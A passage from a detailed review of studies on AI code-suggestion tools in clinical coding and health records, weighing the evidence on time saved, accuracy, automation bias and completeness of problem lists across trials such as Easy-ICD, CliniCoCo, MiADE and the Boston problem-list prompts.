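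Suppose a model does not recognise "decompensated CHF" and a user relying on its suggestions leaves the phrase uncoded in the finished note. A new model trained on many such notes learns to ignore the phrase, so it does not suggest a code to later users either. Wrong suggestions can spread in the same way. Each of the ten people who accepted "persistence" for a cough created an example in which a human appeared to confirm the error.

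Levy and colleagues warned of this feedback loop but did not train a second model to measure it. They also proposed, but did not test, several ways to reduce the risk. One person could annotate the note without pre-filled labels before a second person used the suggestions to fill gaps. The system could highlight phrases without choosing labels for them. It could also plant wrong suggestions and alert users who accepted them.

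Suggestions can distort a model's test results as well as its training data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to identify themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. They then scored GPT-4's labels against those that most workers had chosen, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen the model's suggestions.

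The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions. Unaided workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of 200 quotations, while workers with suggestions found it in 19. The suggestions did not make the work faster, but they made workers more confident in their answers. Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation than most diagnoses, and these workers were not experts, so the effect on clinical coding may be smaller. But a hospital would risk the same kind of inflated score if it tested a model against codes that users had accepted from that model.

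Greater agreement between people can be misleading for the same reason. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 clinical research staff looked for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy in patients' notes, with and without pre-filled labels. The labels cut the median time per note by 43.5%. Agreement on the severity of side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement) for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other.

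Accuracy improved much less. The share of correct severity labels rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The staff did better on a stricter measure, getting every current severity label in a note right 25.9% of the time, up from 19.4%. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that people agreed more because they anchored on the same suggestions, but they could not tell how much of the agreement came from accepting labels without enough checking. The study also could not reproduce the omissions in Levy's second stage, because the staff had to assess the same six conditions in every note.

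### Sample size, stakes and newer models

The groups in Levy and colleagues' first stage had between five and seven people, so one unusual participant could noticeably change a result. The second stage is weaker still. Its reported group sizes add up to 17 instead of 18, and the paper gives the number of suggestions on wrong phrases as 21 in one place and 32 in another. Only three people worked without pre-filled suggestions, so the fall from 74% to 58% depends on a very small comparison group. The change in each person's own performance between the stages is better evidence.

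Mistakes in the experiment could not harm a patient, which may have made participants less careful than they would be at work. But the researchers paid them by the hour, recorded their screens and watched over video as they annotated the first note of each stage. A clinician with patients waiting has more reason than they did to accept the first plausible label.

The list came from an older model that used classical search methods. For some tasks, newer tools include the right answer in their lists more often. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* reports that the right answer was in the top five for 92.6% of diagnoses and 93.6% of surgical procedures. That tool mapped hospitals' own terms to SNOMED CT, which is easier than interpreting phrases in a note.

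Software still has trouble finding every relevant phrase in a note and linking it to the right concept. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes the system that led SNOMED International's benchmark for this task in October 2026. The system scored 0.54 out of 1 for overlap between its labelled text and the reference annotations. Most of its errors involved concepts absent from its training notes, which covered only 6,595 of about 219,000 possible concepts. Systems that pre-fill whole notes therefore still depend on people to add what they miss.

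A newer model with higher coverage gives people fewer lists that lack the right answer, but its failures may be harder to predict. Levy's participants could learn that the software tended to fail on unusual wording. If a language model handles most unusual wording well but fails on a phrase that looks simple, its users will be in much the same position as the people with the weakened list.

### Later experiments

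No later study appears to have removed right answers from lists of clinical codes, but an experiment with images found a similar loss. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 members of the public to label pictures from a set of 1,000 categories. Some saw a model's top ten suggestions and could also search for other labels. For one group of badly distorted pictures, the list contained the right answer only 20% of the time. People with the list labelled about 30% of these pictures correctly, compared with 52% of people without suggestions. This 22-point loss is close to the 23 points that Levy's participants lost when the right answer was removed, although it comes from only ten pictures.

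The closest later test with clinical codes is Lee, Choi and colleagues' *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (2026). Three health information managers at a Korean hospital coded 2,261 short pieces of clinical text using an ordinary SNOMED CT browser. About five months later, they coded the same text with 20 suggestions for each piece and the browser still available. The study did not manipulate the list of suggestions.

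Coders took 54% less time with the suggestions, and the share of texts for which the first recorded concept was right rose from 83.7% to 86.8%. They found 21% of concepts outside the list, so they were still searching. But all of them worked without suggestions first, so practice may have helped them in the second round. The size of the saving is also uncertain because the coders reported their own times for the first round, while software timed the second.

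On average, the model's first five suggestions contained 73.4% of the right concepts for a text, but the coders recorded only 68.6% when they had the list, so they must have passed over some correct suggestions among the first five. The list's effect on completeness varied by coder. One coder's share of the right concepts rose from 62.6% to 76.0% with the list, while another's fell from 65.9% to 62.7%.

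## Trials with people who code hospital records

Levy's participants labelled one phrase at a time, whereas a hospital coder reads the record of a whole stay, decides which conditions count under the coding rules, and then finds a code for each. A list of suggestions speeds up the last step, but it saves reading time only if the coder reads less of the record.

This limits how much time a list can safely save. Suppose a coder reads a record for 4 minutes and then spends 20 seconds finding each of six codes, for a total of 6 minutes. If a list cuts the average search to 8 seconds, as in the first example of the time model, the total falls to 4 minutes 48 seconds, a saving of 20%. If the saving is much larger, either searching takes up more of the job than in this example or the coder has stopped reading parts of the record.

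### Easy-ICD on long and short notes

Chomutare tested Easy-ICD, the Norwegian tool that suggests five to seven codes for digestive diseases, in a crossover trial, where everyone works both with and without the tool. The analysis covers 15 people in Norway and Sweden, 11 of whom had more than five years' experience of coding. Each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries in one sitting, first ten long ones (307 words on average) and then ten short ones (166 words). Participants could look up codes on both versions of the screen, according to the trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024).

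Nine people coded the long notes unaided and the short notes with the tool. The other six did the reverse.

| Group | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people | No tool: 270 seconds, 62% correct | With tool: 119 seconds, 70% correct |
| Six people | With tool: 121.5 seconds, 67% correct | No tool: 101.5 seconds, 60% correct |

The times are medians per note. On long notes, people with the tool were faster by an estimated 123 seconds, or 46% of the unaided time. The paper's estimate is smaller than the 148.5-second gap between the two medians, probably because it is the median difference across all pairs of one note coded without the tool and one coded with it. On short notes, people with the tool were slower by an estimated 11 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

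Accuracy was higher with the tool on both kinds of note, but neither difference was statistically significant. For long notes, the results are compatible with anything from an 11-point loss to a 20-point gain.

Chomutare concludes that tools like this help most with long notes. That would make sense if long notes take more effort to turn into search terms or need more codes. But the comparison for each kind of note is between different people, so a difference between the groups could also explain the result.

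The group of six may simply have been faster. The notes were in Swedish, and only one of the six was Norwegian, compared with six of the nine in the other group. Five of the six had more than five years' experience, compared with six of the nine. If this group took 38% less time than the other on any given note, and the tool cut times by 27% regardless of note length, the medians would match the four in the table. Note length would then have no effect on how much the tool helps.

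The times with the tool also fit this explanation. People took almost exactly as long to code the long notes as the short ones, although the long notes had nearly twice as many words. Either the tool led people to read much less of the long notes, or faster people were coding them.

A standard crossover analysis compares each person's times with and without the tool, so differences in speed between people largely cancel out. The protocol included these paired tests, but the trial paper left them out because the notes in the two halves differed so much in length. Paired tests would have given a better estimate of the tool's average effect, but they could not have supported the finding about length. All the long notes were in one half and all the short notes in the other, so a tool that helps more with long notes would look the same as a difference in speed between the groups. Giving everyone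 long and short notes in both halves would have avoided this problem.

The definition of a long note also changed. The protocol set the threshold at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the long notes in the trial averaged 307 words, so many of them might have counted as short under the original plan. They are also short compared with the full record of a complicated hospital stay.

### Other weaknesses of the trial

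The statistical tests treated the 150 long notes as if 150 different people had coded them. Someone who is slow on one note tends to be slow on the next, so ten notes from one person carry less information than ten notes from ten people. If times from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 150 notes carry about as much information as 41 independent ones. The reported probability of less than 0.1% that chance alone would produce such a large time difference is therefore too low.

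The website assigned people to the two groups alternately rather than at random. This probably did little harm, since nobody could choose a group, but groups of nine and six can differ greatly by chance under any method of assignment. Recruitment was difficult. The researchers invited more than 100 coders and heard that some feared AI would take their jobs. Those who took part may have liked new technology more than most coders do.

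The correct answers came mainly from one senior Swedish coder, who could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. The protocol had described two coders working independently and then resolving their disagreements. The French physicians who recoded intensive care records often disagreed about the main diagnosis, so some of the answers counted as errors in the trial may be reasonable choices by experienced people.

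The most useful missing analysis is of coders' performance on notes for which the list lacked the right code. The website recorded every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, changed or ignored it. The protocol also included a plan to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how these affected their performance, but the trial paper reports no such analysis. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% could therefore include losses on notes where the list was wrong, outweighed by larger gains on notes where it was right.

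### Better codes but no time saved

An earlier Taiwanese experiment found the opposite pattern, with better coding but no time saved. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked eight hospital coders to code real discharge notes, first without help and then with codes predicted by a neural network. A ninth, more experienced coder provided the correct answers. With the predictions, the coders' median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while their median time per case barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

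The F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the codes entered that are right, and recall is the share of the codes needed that the coder entered. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. It can be calculated as:

2 × correct codes ÷ (codes entered + codes needed)

Suppose a record needs six codes, and a coder enters five of them plus one wrong code. The F1 score is 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.83. If the coder finds the missing code but leaves the wrong one, the score rises to 2 × 6 ÷ (7 + 6), or 0.92. If the coder instead deletes the wrong code but doesn't find the missing one, the score is 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 6), or 0.91.

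A rise in F1 like the one in Taiwan could therefore come from fewer omissions, fewer wrong codes or both. Omissions and wrong codes affect the patient's record differently, but the paper does not report the coders' precision and recall separately. F1 also gives every code equal weight, and when a coder enters a vague code instead of the specific one, it counts two errors, one wrong code and one missing code.

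Each of the eight coders coded ten cases without the tool, then five different cases with it. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to practice or to easier cases in the second part.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the coders saved no time because they were new to the system and the cases were fairly simple. In a questionnaire, the coders reported that a case normally takes 20 to 40 minutes, several times as long as in the experiment. The simplicity of the cases is therefore a plausible explanation, and it fits the idea that a list saves more time on harder records.

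The paper also describes the platform as shortening coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds. The 30 seconds is the time the software takes to make its predictions. A person still has to check them, and in the experiment, coding took just as long with the predictions as without them.

### Who benefits from suggestions

In the Taiwan trial, the tool's effect on coding time varied widely between coders. Five of the eight were faster with the tool and three were slower. The two who had been slowest without it each saved more than two minutes per case, while one of the fastest took two and a half minutes longer. The time model predicts this pattern, since a list replaces more work for someone who searches slowly.

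Accuracy followed a similar pattern. The three coders with the lowest F1 scores gained 0.18 on average, compared with 0.04 for the three with the highest. Two coders, both above the median at the start, did slightly worse with the tool. Some of this would happen without any tool, because a coder who drew unusually hard cases in the first part would probably draw easier ones in the second. But the pattern also fits the earlier calculation that people who are already accurate have little to gain from a list and more to lose.

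A Chinese study by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, compared coders with different levels of experience. It tested a system called CliniCoCo with nine coders at one hospital: seniors with more than five years' experience, juniors with one to five years, and interns with less than a year. All nine coded the same ten records, but each used only one of three set-ups: no AI, plain suggestions, or the full CliniCoCo screen. The full screen highlighted the text behind each suggestion, showed similar past records, and had a slider to set the model's minimum confidence for displaying a code.

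Coding took about 10 to 12 minutes per record with either form of AI, which was 30 to 40% less time than without it (40% according to the abstract). Coders with the full screen were slightly slower than those with plain suggestions, possibly because they spent time using the extra features, but their codes were more accurate.

Gao and colleagues also report that senior coders' F1 score rose from 0.72 to more than 0.93. These scores come from different people, so the rise does not represent an individual coder's improvement. The nine coders were spread over three levels of experience and three set-ups, so each combination may have had only one person. An unusually good senior coder in one set-up could account for much of the difference.

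Interns with AI had recall and precision about 25 points higher than interns without it, the largest gain of any group, but they did worse than the model would have done alone. They must have rejected some correct suggestions, added wrong codes of their own, or both. Junior and senior coders with AI did better than either the model or people working alone. Inexperienced coders may therefore gain the most from suggestions but be the least able to correct them.

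CliniCoCo also helped coders correct mistakes in doctors' lists of diagnoses. To create the test records, the researchers took real ones and made some diagnoses too vague, replaced others with wrong ones and deleted some. Coders using the full screen corrected many more of these mistakes than coders without AI, and did about three times as well on missing diagnoses. Here the model had access to the whole record, so it could suggest conditions missing from the doctor's list. This is the clearest sign in these trials that suggestions can make records more complete, although the model could suggest only 100 fairly common codes.

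### Suggestions with evidence

You, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MKE-Coder* that how a system presents its suggestions may matter as much as whether it makes them. Four coders, two novices and two with two to five years' experience, coded the same 100 Chinese records three times, three weeks apart. In one round they worked alone, in another they saw codes from an existing model, and in another they saw codes from the new MKE-Coder system with passages from the record that supported each code.

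Suggestions with evidence improved the two novices' accuracy by 8.65% and their speed by 34.15%, compared with working alone. For the more experienced pair, the gains were 3.35% and 37.38%.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions came without evidence. The published figures imply that such suggestions raised novices' accuracy by about 2% and the experienced pair's hardly at all. They also imply a time saving of roughly 3 to 11%, depending on how You and colleagues calculated speed. That is far below CliniCoCo's 30 to 40% and fits the example at the start of this section, in which faster searching alone had a modest effect on total time.

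The two systems used different models, so the evidence passages may not explain the whole gap. In tests, MKE-Coder's first choice was right more often than the older model's (74.3% compared with 68.5%). The older model scored slightly higher for the top five codes (94.6% compared with 92.7%), so a shortage of good candidates in its lists does not explain why it did worse.

Evidence passages save time partly because they let people read less. You et al. intend coders to trust a code and skip the rest of the record when the passages fully support it. The coders judged that almost half of the sets of passages fully supported the code and that nearly all the others partly supported it.

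Reading only the passages on the screen is a reasonable way to check a suggested code, but it does little to help a coder find a condition the system has missed, because those passages concern only the conditions it has found. A coder who reads nothing else about the 74-year-old woman in the earlier example could quickly confirm atrial fibrillation and never see the line about her smoking. The coders also said that seeing evidence made them trust the system more and forgive its mistakes more readily, which could encourage them to skip even more of the record. The study did not measure whether they missed more unlisted conditions.

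### Language models in daily coding work

The systems in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Easy-ICD, Chen's system and CliniCoCo all build on BERT, a type of language model from 2018 used mainly to classify text. The models in the Mount Sinai study, which could look up similar cases, often chose better codes than physicians did. The older trials are therefore little help in judging how good a current list would be, though people's habits in using a list may have changed less.

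The largest trial with generative language models took place at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, from October to December 2024. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,688 discharge summaries that ten certified coders handled during their normal work. Each week, a randomised schedule assigned each coder to work without AI or with one of three models. Two, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral, were language models trained on medical text, and the third, HAN, was an older kind of neural network. The coders knew whether they had AI but not which model.

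Average coding time was shorter with each of the three models than without AI. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN.

The quality of the suggestions doesn't easily explain this order. When the researchers tested the models on summaries from the trial, BioMistral found about 73% of the codes, PubMedGPT-2 42% and HAN 17%. A careful coder should save the most time with the model that leaves the fewest codes to search for. The coders may have searched less than they should have when PubMedGPT-2 missed a code, or its shorter output may have been quicker to review. Much of the saving may also have been unrelated to the suggestions.

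Changes over time could have produced some of this effect. The share of summaries that coders handled with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so much of the coding without AI came early in the trial. If coders became faster for any other reason, or the workload became easier, the analysis would have attributed the gain to the AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week. Like the Easy-ICD analysis, theirs also treated the coding sessions as independent, although all the sessions in this trial came from the same ten people. The trial ended early because of a national change to a new version of the codes.

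Dai and colleagues say accuracy was maintained, but their main results compare the accuracy of the models, not of the codes people entered with and without them. Comparing the entered codes matters most for PubMedGPT-2, because it would show whether coders saved time by leaving out codes the model had missed.

The coders liked BioMistral best, even though PubMedGPT-2 saved more time. They liked HAN least, although it highlighted the key terms behind its suggestions. Explanations may therefore do little to make coders like a model that is usually wrong. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than older colleagues. Dai and colleagues think the less experienced coders may have been unsure how to check the suggestions. One coder, who was close to retirement, refused to use AI and left the trial.

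More recent tests have found larger time savings. Ruhwedel, Rogasch and colleagues (2026) tried ChatGPT-5 on reports of PET/CT scans, which combine two kinds of body imaging. *ChatGPT-5 May Speed Up Radiology ICD-10 Coding* reports that coding with the model's help took far less time than manual coding and gave comparable results. When the model's code differed from the one in the hospital database, reviewers who did not know which was which often preferred the model's. Scoring a model against existing codes can therefore count its improvements as errors. A scan report is a single document on a limited subject, so a coder has less to read or overlook than in the record of a hospital stay.

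Two Singapore hospitals tried a language model called Russell-GPT on a broader task. *Meet Russell-GPT*, by NUHS, the hospital group that built the model, explains that it gathers and condenses the information in a record so that coders can concentrate on choosing codes. It therefore cuts reading time as well as search time, but coders may miss a condition that the summary omits. NUHS puts the model's accuracy at about 90% and has people review the rest.

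CHI's *Automated Medical Coding Optimization using Russell GPT and Endeavour AI* reports that coding time in the pilot fell from 15 minutes per case to 5. That is a reduction of two-thirds, although the same summary gives the efficiency gain as 33%. CHI also treats a rise in the hospitals' casemix index from 2.95 to 3.05 as a sign of better accuracy. This index uses the codes to estimate how serious and costly a hospital's cases are on average. It would rise if coders recorded real complications they used to miss, but also if they accepted suggestions for complications the patients did not have.

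## What happened when suggestions were added to live health records

A tool that does well in a trial with hospital coders may still go unused in a clinic, because coders have to code every record that reaches them, while clinicians can usually leave codes out of their notes.

MiADE, which suggests SNOMED CT diagnoses when a clinician saves a note, went largely unused. McErlean and colleagues enrolled 85 clinicians at University College London Hospitals, most of them resident doctors or consultants, who had access to the tool for a median of 270 days. Only 24 ever used it to get suggestions.

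Even so, participants recorded more diagnoses after the launch on 26 February 2024. The researchers analysed 12,309 outpatient visits from the four months before the launch and the year after it. The average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 0.665 to 0.904. After allowing for differences between clinicians and for changes over time, they estimated an increase of 23.7%.

### The same increase without the tool

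Of the 40 participants who saw outpatients, 14 received suggestions from MiADE and 26 had access but did not use it. Recording rose by about the same amount in both groups:

| | Used MiADE (14 clinicians) | Did not use it (26 clinicians) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnoses per visit, before launch | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Diagnoses per visit, after launch | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Visits with at least one diagnosis, before | 49.6% | 41.0% |
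| Visits with at least one diagnosis, after | 54.0% | 40.1% |
| Share of later diagnoses entered through MiADE | 12.2% | 0% |

The 26 never saw a suggestion, so something else must have raised recording among them. They had all volunteered for a study about recording diagnoses, which may have made them more attentive to it. The hospital may also have changed in other ways during the year. McErlean and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, other factors could explain the increase.

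The users entered 429 of their 3,525 later diagnoses through MiADE. Even if they would have left out all 429 without the tool, it would account for only 0.13 diagnoses per visit, which is just over half of the users' increase and about a fifth of the increase across all 40 clinicians. The tool's true contribution is probably smaller, since the users would have entered some of these diagnoses by hand.

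One result favours the tool. The share of visits with at least one diagnosis rose by 4.4 percentage points among users and fell slightly among non-users. MiADE may therefore have helped some clinicians record a coded diagnosis for patients who would otherwise have had none. But the 14 users chose to use it, and in such a small group a few enthusiastic people could have produced this difference.

Inpatient records did not improve. Before the launch, 113 of 1,263 billing diagnoses (8.9%) had a matching entry on the patient's problem list, the running list of conditions in their record. Afterwards, 170 of 3,336 (5.1%) did. MiADE is unlikely to have caused the fall, because the analysis covered all patients of the participating teams, and in some teams few doctors had joined the study. Also, most of the inpatient users were resident doctors, who move to a new post every four to six months. The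 result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of suggestions when doctors see them.

### Time saved in testing but not in the clinic

Before MiADE's launch, Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues timed five doctors entering lists of ten problems (*Design and implementation of a natural language processing system*, 2025). The doctors took an average of 132 seconds with the hospital's usual search and 14 seconds with MiADE, a reduction of 89%. The researchers used artificial notes containing the exact SNOMED CT names to measure the largest saving the tool could offer.

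In the clinic, some users felt that MiADE slowed their documentation. It took 3.25 seconds on average to process a note, and observers saw it get stuck.

These findings are compatible because the alternative to using the tool was ten searches in the test, but in the clinic it was often entering no codes at all. Only 18 of 39 clinicians who answered a survey question said they usually or always used problem lists in outpatient clinics, and 10 of 40 said so for ward rounds. As in the time model, suggestions could not save time for clinicians who would not have searched, and could only add to it.

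Clinicians who regularly entered codes could have saved more time with MiADE, but they tended to stick with their usual method. Those who rarely entered codes found it more useful, although using it took them extra time and the benefit was a fuller record, which mostly helps other people.

Use of MiADE fell from an average of 5.6 people a week during the first five weeks to 1.4 a week after that. Some participants did not remember the training video, and some did not know that they had the tool. Half of the 12 people who answered the final survey called it very or moderately useful, but people who had stopped using it had little reason to reply.

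### Suggestions in the usual entry box

MiADE users had to switch the feature on when they saved a note. Hospital Clínic de Barcelona instead built its suggestions into the box where clinicians enter a patient's health problems. *From Admission to Discharge* (Asensio Blasco, Borrat Frigola and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The clinician types a problem in Catalan or Spanish, sees up to five SNOMED CT concepts ranked by the model's confidence, and picks one or selects "none of the above".

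Uptake was on a different scale from London's. Between 9 April and 4 October 2024, the hospital recorded 118,534 health problems. Clinicians coded 74.2% of them with the tool, documentation specialists coded 23.3%, and 2.5% remained uncoded. For 117,147 entries, the researchers could also analyse what the clinician selected:

| Clinician's choice | Share of entries |
|---|---:|
| First suggestion | 54.6% |
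| Second to fifth suggestion | 24.8% |
| None of the suggestions | 20.6% |

Almost a third of the clinicians' picks came from below the first line, so the list gave them useful options that a single suggestion would have left out. But the study had no comparison period or control group. Asensio Blasco and colleagues say that entries were inconsistent and often uncoded before the change, but do not measure how complete or accurate those entries were. The usage figures therefore do not show how much the system improved the records.

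The "none of the above" option probably made clinicians less tempted to pick a suggestion that was close but wrong, because they could reject the whole list without having to search. With one click, they could leave the original text for a specialist to code. This moved the work to the specialists, who coded 27,588 entries in about six months, or roughly 150 a day.

Like type-ahead search, the list could do little to remind anyone of a condition they had forgotten. It also drew on a local catalogue that had 7,364 concepts at launch and later grew to 10,267 after departments asked for missing ones. Until a missing condition was added, the list could offer only a similar one.

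An emergency department in Boston let nurses record, with almost no typing, why a patient had come in. *Improving documentation of presenting problems in the emergency department* (Greenbaum, Jernite and Halpern, 2019) evaluated three changes that the hospital made at once: a standard vocabulary of presenting problems, an autocomplete that ranked them by how likely they were for the patient, and a list of the top five. A model ranked the problems using the patient's vital signs and a brief note by the nurse.

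The study covered 279,231 visits. The share with fully structured presenting problems rose from 26.2% to 97.2%, and the average number of keystrokes per problem fell from 11.6 to 0.6. Given that average, nurses must have entered at least 40% of problems without typing anything.

The new vocabulary may account for much of the rise in structured data, since free text that matched no standard term counted as unstructured. The comparison also spans a long time. The review *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision‐Making* reports 32 months of development between the 12 months measured before the changes and the 16 months measured after them. The fall in keystrokes is easier to credit to the autocomplete and the list, because a standard vocabulary alone does not save typing.

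Suggestions saved less typing in doctors' notes. In *Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete* (2020), Gopinath, Agrawal and colleagues describe a tool they built for the same hospital. It suggests conditions, symptoms, medications and laboratory tests as a doctor types. Choosing a suggestion inserts the term and links it to a standard concept. One physician used the tool to write 40 notes over two shifts. Terms took an average of 4.32 keystrokes to enter instead of 11.85. The paper reports a 67% reduction, although these averages give about 64%.

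The physician tagged 8.4 terms per note but used autocomplete for only about half of them, typing the rest and then labelling them. Autocomplete therefore saved about 33 keystrokes per note. That is 10 seconds for someone who types 200 characters a minute, before subtracting any time spent reading suggestions.

This autocomplete could still act as a reminder, because after a phrase such as "history of" it suggests conditions before the doctor types any letters. It ranks conditions from the patient's past notes first, which helps with a long history, since the median patient's past notes mentioned 65 conditions. For a condition that was new to a patient with past notes, it did no better than ranking terms by how common they were. Ranking past conditions first could also spread old mistakes, because a diagnosis once recorded in error would move up the list at the next visit.

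In *MedKnowts*, Murray, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) tested a later version for a month with four scribes, who write notes for doctors. The scribes found it easy to use and thought it saved them time. Users of earlier versions had disliked having to type a special character to call up suggestions, so the new version offered suggestions automatically and also recognised terms typed in full. This fits the contrast between London and Barcelona, where people used a list that appeared during their normal work far more than one they had to remember to open.

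### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

Automatic suggestions can become a nuisance if most are unwanted. MiADE originally suggested diagnoses, symptoms and other findings from text under a relevant heading, such as "Problem list", plus at most one item from the rest of the note. A month after the launch, the team held a focus group with clinicians, and then, from 15 April 2024, limited MiADE's suggestions to diagnoses under a relevant heading.

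In outpatient clinics, clinicians accepted 21.6% of suggestions (155 of 719) with the old filter and 77.0% (274 of 356) with the new one. At those rates, a clinician adding 20 diagnoses would have had to look through about 93 suggestions with the old filter and 26 with the new one.

Clinicians probably turned down many suggestions that were true, because a symptom such as a cough can be in the note without belonging on the problem list. The low initial acceptance rate therefore does not mean that four in five suggestions were wrong. When Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested the system on 50 discharge summaries, 61% of its suggested symptoms and diagnoses matched the reference answers, although outpatient notes may be harder for it.

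The filter may not fully explain the rise in acceptance either. Use had already fallen two weeks before the change, and the people who had stopped using the tool did not return when the suggestions improved. Most of the later suggestions therefore went to a small group who had kept using it and who may have been more inclined to accept its suggestions all along.

By a rough estimate, the narrower filter removed three-quarters of the suggestions but only a fifth of the accepted ones. The calculation counts inpatient and outpatient use together and assumes that the weekly averages held throughout. Each active user saw about 28 suggestions a week before the change and 7 after it, and accepted about 6 a week before and 5 after. The loss of accepted suggestions could be larger if those who kept using MiADE were also its heaviest users.

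The filter may have left out the diagnoses that were most useful for making records complete. A clinician who writes "heart failure" under the heading "Diagnoses" has already decided to list it, so MiADE only saves them from finding the code. A condition in the body of the note is easier to forget. If the note about the 74-year-old woman mentioned her smoking only in the story of her illness, the narrower filter would never suggest nicotine dependence. Some clinicians said that MiADE had prompted them to add conditions outside their own specialty, and the narrower filter put that kind of benefit at risk.

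McErlean and colleagues could not measure this loss because MiADE did not keep the text it processed. They also do not report how many suggestions accepted under the old filter came from outside the headings. The old filter allowed at most one such suggestion per note, so its results could not show how much a full search of the text would add.

Jiang-Kells and colleagues had good reason to leave this text out, because their software was worse at interpreting ordinary sentences than lists. They warn that it might mistake "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected" for a diagnosis of lung cancer, which would be a serious commission error if a busy clinician accepted it. They expect large language models to understand context better. With a better model, a hospital could suggest more conditions from the body of a note without adding as many wrong ones, though clinicians might still reject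 true suggestions that they do not want on the list.

### Prompts tested against a control group

The best evidence that suggestions make live records more complete comes from prompts for missing diagnoses, which are based on medications, laboratory results and billing codes. For example, if a patient takes a diabetes drug and has high blood sugar results but no diabetes on the problem list, the system suggests adding it. Such a prompt can remind a clinician of a condition that the current note does not mention.

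*Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of prompts for 17 conditions in primary care practices in Boston. The researchers divided the practices into 28 areas and randomly chose 14 to receive the prompts for six months. When a clinician saved a note, a window listed any conditions that seemed to be missing, with a reason for each. The boxes beside them were already ticked, so one click could add them all.

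Clinicians accepted 41.1% of 17,043 prompts. During the six-month trial, clinicians with prompts added 10,016 entries for the 17 conditions, and those without prompts added 3,739. For heart failure, the counts were 373 and 97. In the six months before the trial, clinicians in the areas that later received prompts had added slightly fewer entries than those in the other areas, so the difference did not predate the trial.

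A larger trial produced a similar increase, although clinicians accepted a smaller share of the prompts. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, tested prompts for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases at four American health systems for up to a year. They randomly assigned individual clinicians to see the prompts or not. For the control group, the software worked out when a prompt would have appeared but did not show it.

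These hidden prompts provide the comparison that the MiADE study lacked. Clinicians who saw prompts added the missing problem in 22.1% of 288,832 cases, compared with 2.3% of 298,817 cases in the control group, where clinicians had no help. So about nine in ten of the problems added with prompts would otherwise have stayed off the list. After adjustment for earlier differences, clinicians with prompts added 4.6 times as many problems in total as the control group.

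More than half of the accepted prompts were for hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fats such as cholesterol in the blood). Clinicians accepted 32.6% of hyperlipidaemia prompts, compared with 11.7% for heart failure and 9.3% for heart attack. The total therefore overstates the effect on some of the more serious diagnoses.

Even with prompts, most of the missing problems stayed off the list. The researchers suggest that clinicians may not have read the prompts, may not have seen updating the list as their job, or may have been tired of alerts. The design of the prompts differed between the four sites, and at two of them clinicians could not add the problem directly from the prompt. The trial could not separate the effects of these differences. The researchers also mention an earlier project in which paying junior doctors $1.45 per chart to confirm one type of missing entry worked at least twice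 as well as a prompt.

Acceptance can be even lower. In *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness*, Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025) examined 11 types of diagnosis alert at an academic hospital and a community hospital between February and July 2025. Clinicians accepted 9.87% of 20,577 alerts.

### Which studies checked the new entries

An acceptance rate depends on whether researchers count lists or individual suggestions. In Barcelona, clinicians chose something from 79.4% of the lists, but if every list had contained five concepts, they would have accepted only 16% of the individual suggestions. A high rate can also include wrong suggestions that clinicians accepted too readily, so researchers have to check whether the entries are correct.

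| System | Comparison | Accepted | Check of the new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiADE in outpatient clinics (McErlean and colleagues) | Before and after | 21.6%, later 77.0% of suggestions | None |
| Barcelona problem list (Asensio Blasco and colleagues) | None | A choice from 79.4% of lists | None |
| Boston triage (Greenbaum and colleagues) | Before and after | Not reported | Reviewers rated quality |
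| Boston doctors' notes (Gopinath and colleagues) | Keystrokes with and without autocomplete | Not reported | None |
| Boston prompts (Wright and colleagues) | Randomised | 41.1% of prompts | Chart audit |
| Prompts at four health systems (Wright and colleagues) | Randomised | 22.1% of prompts | None |

The Boston trial of prompts has the strongest check on whether accepted prompts were correct. For 1,178 of them, a member of the research team searched the patient's chart for a doctor's note of the condition. After weighting the sample to represent all accepted prompts, the researchers found support for 89.8%. Some of the remaining patients were close to a diagnosis, such as those with pre-diabetes. Others met the criteria for a disease that no doctor had written down, and some entries may have been wrong.

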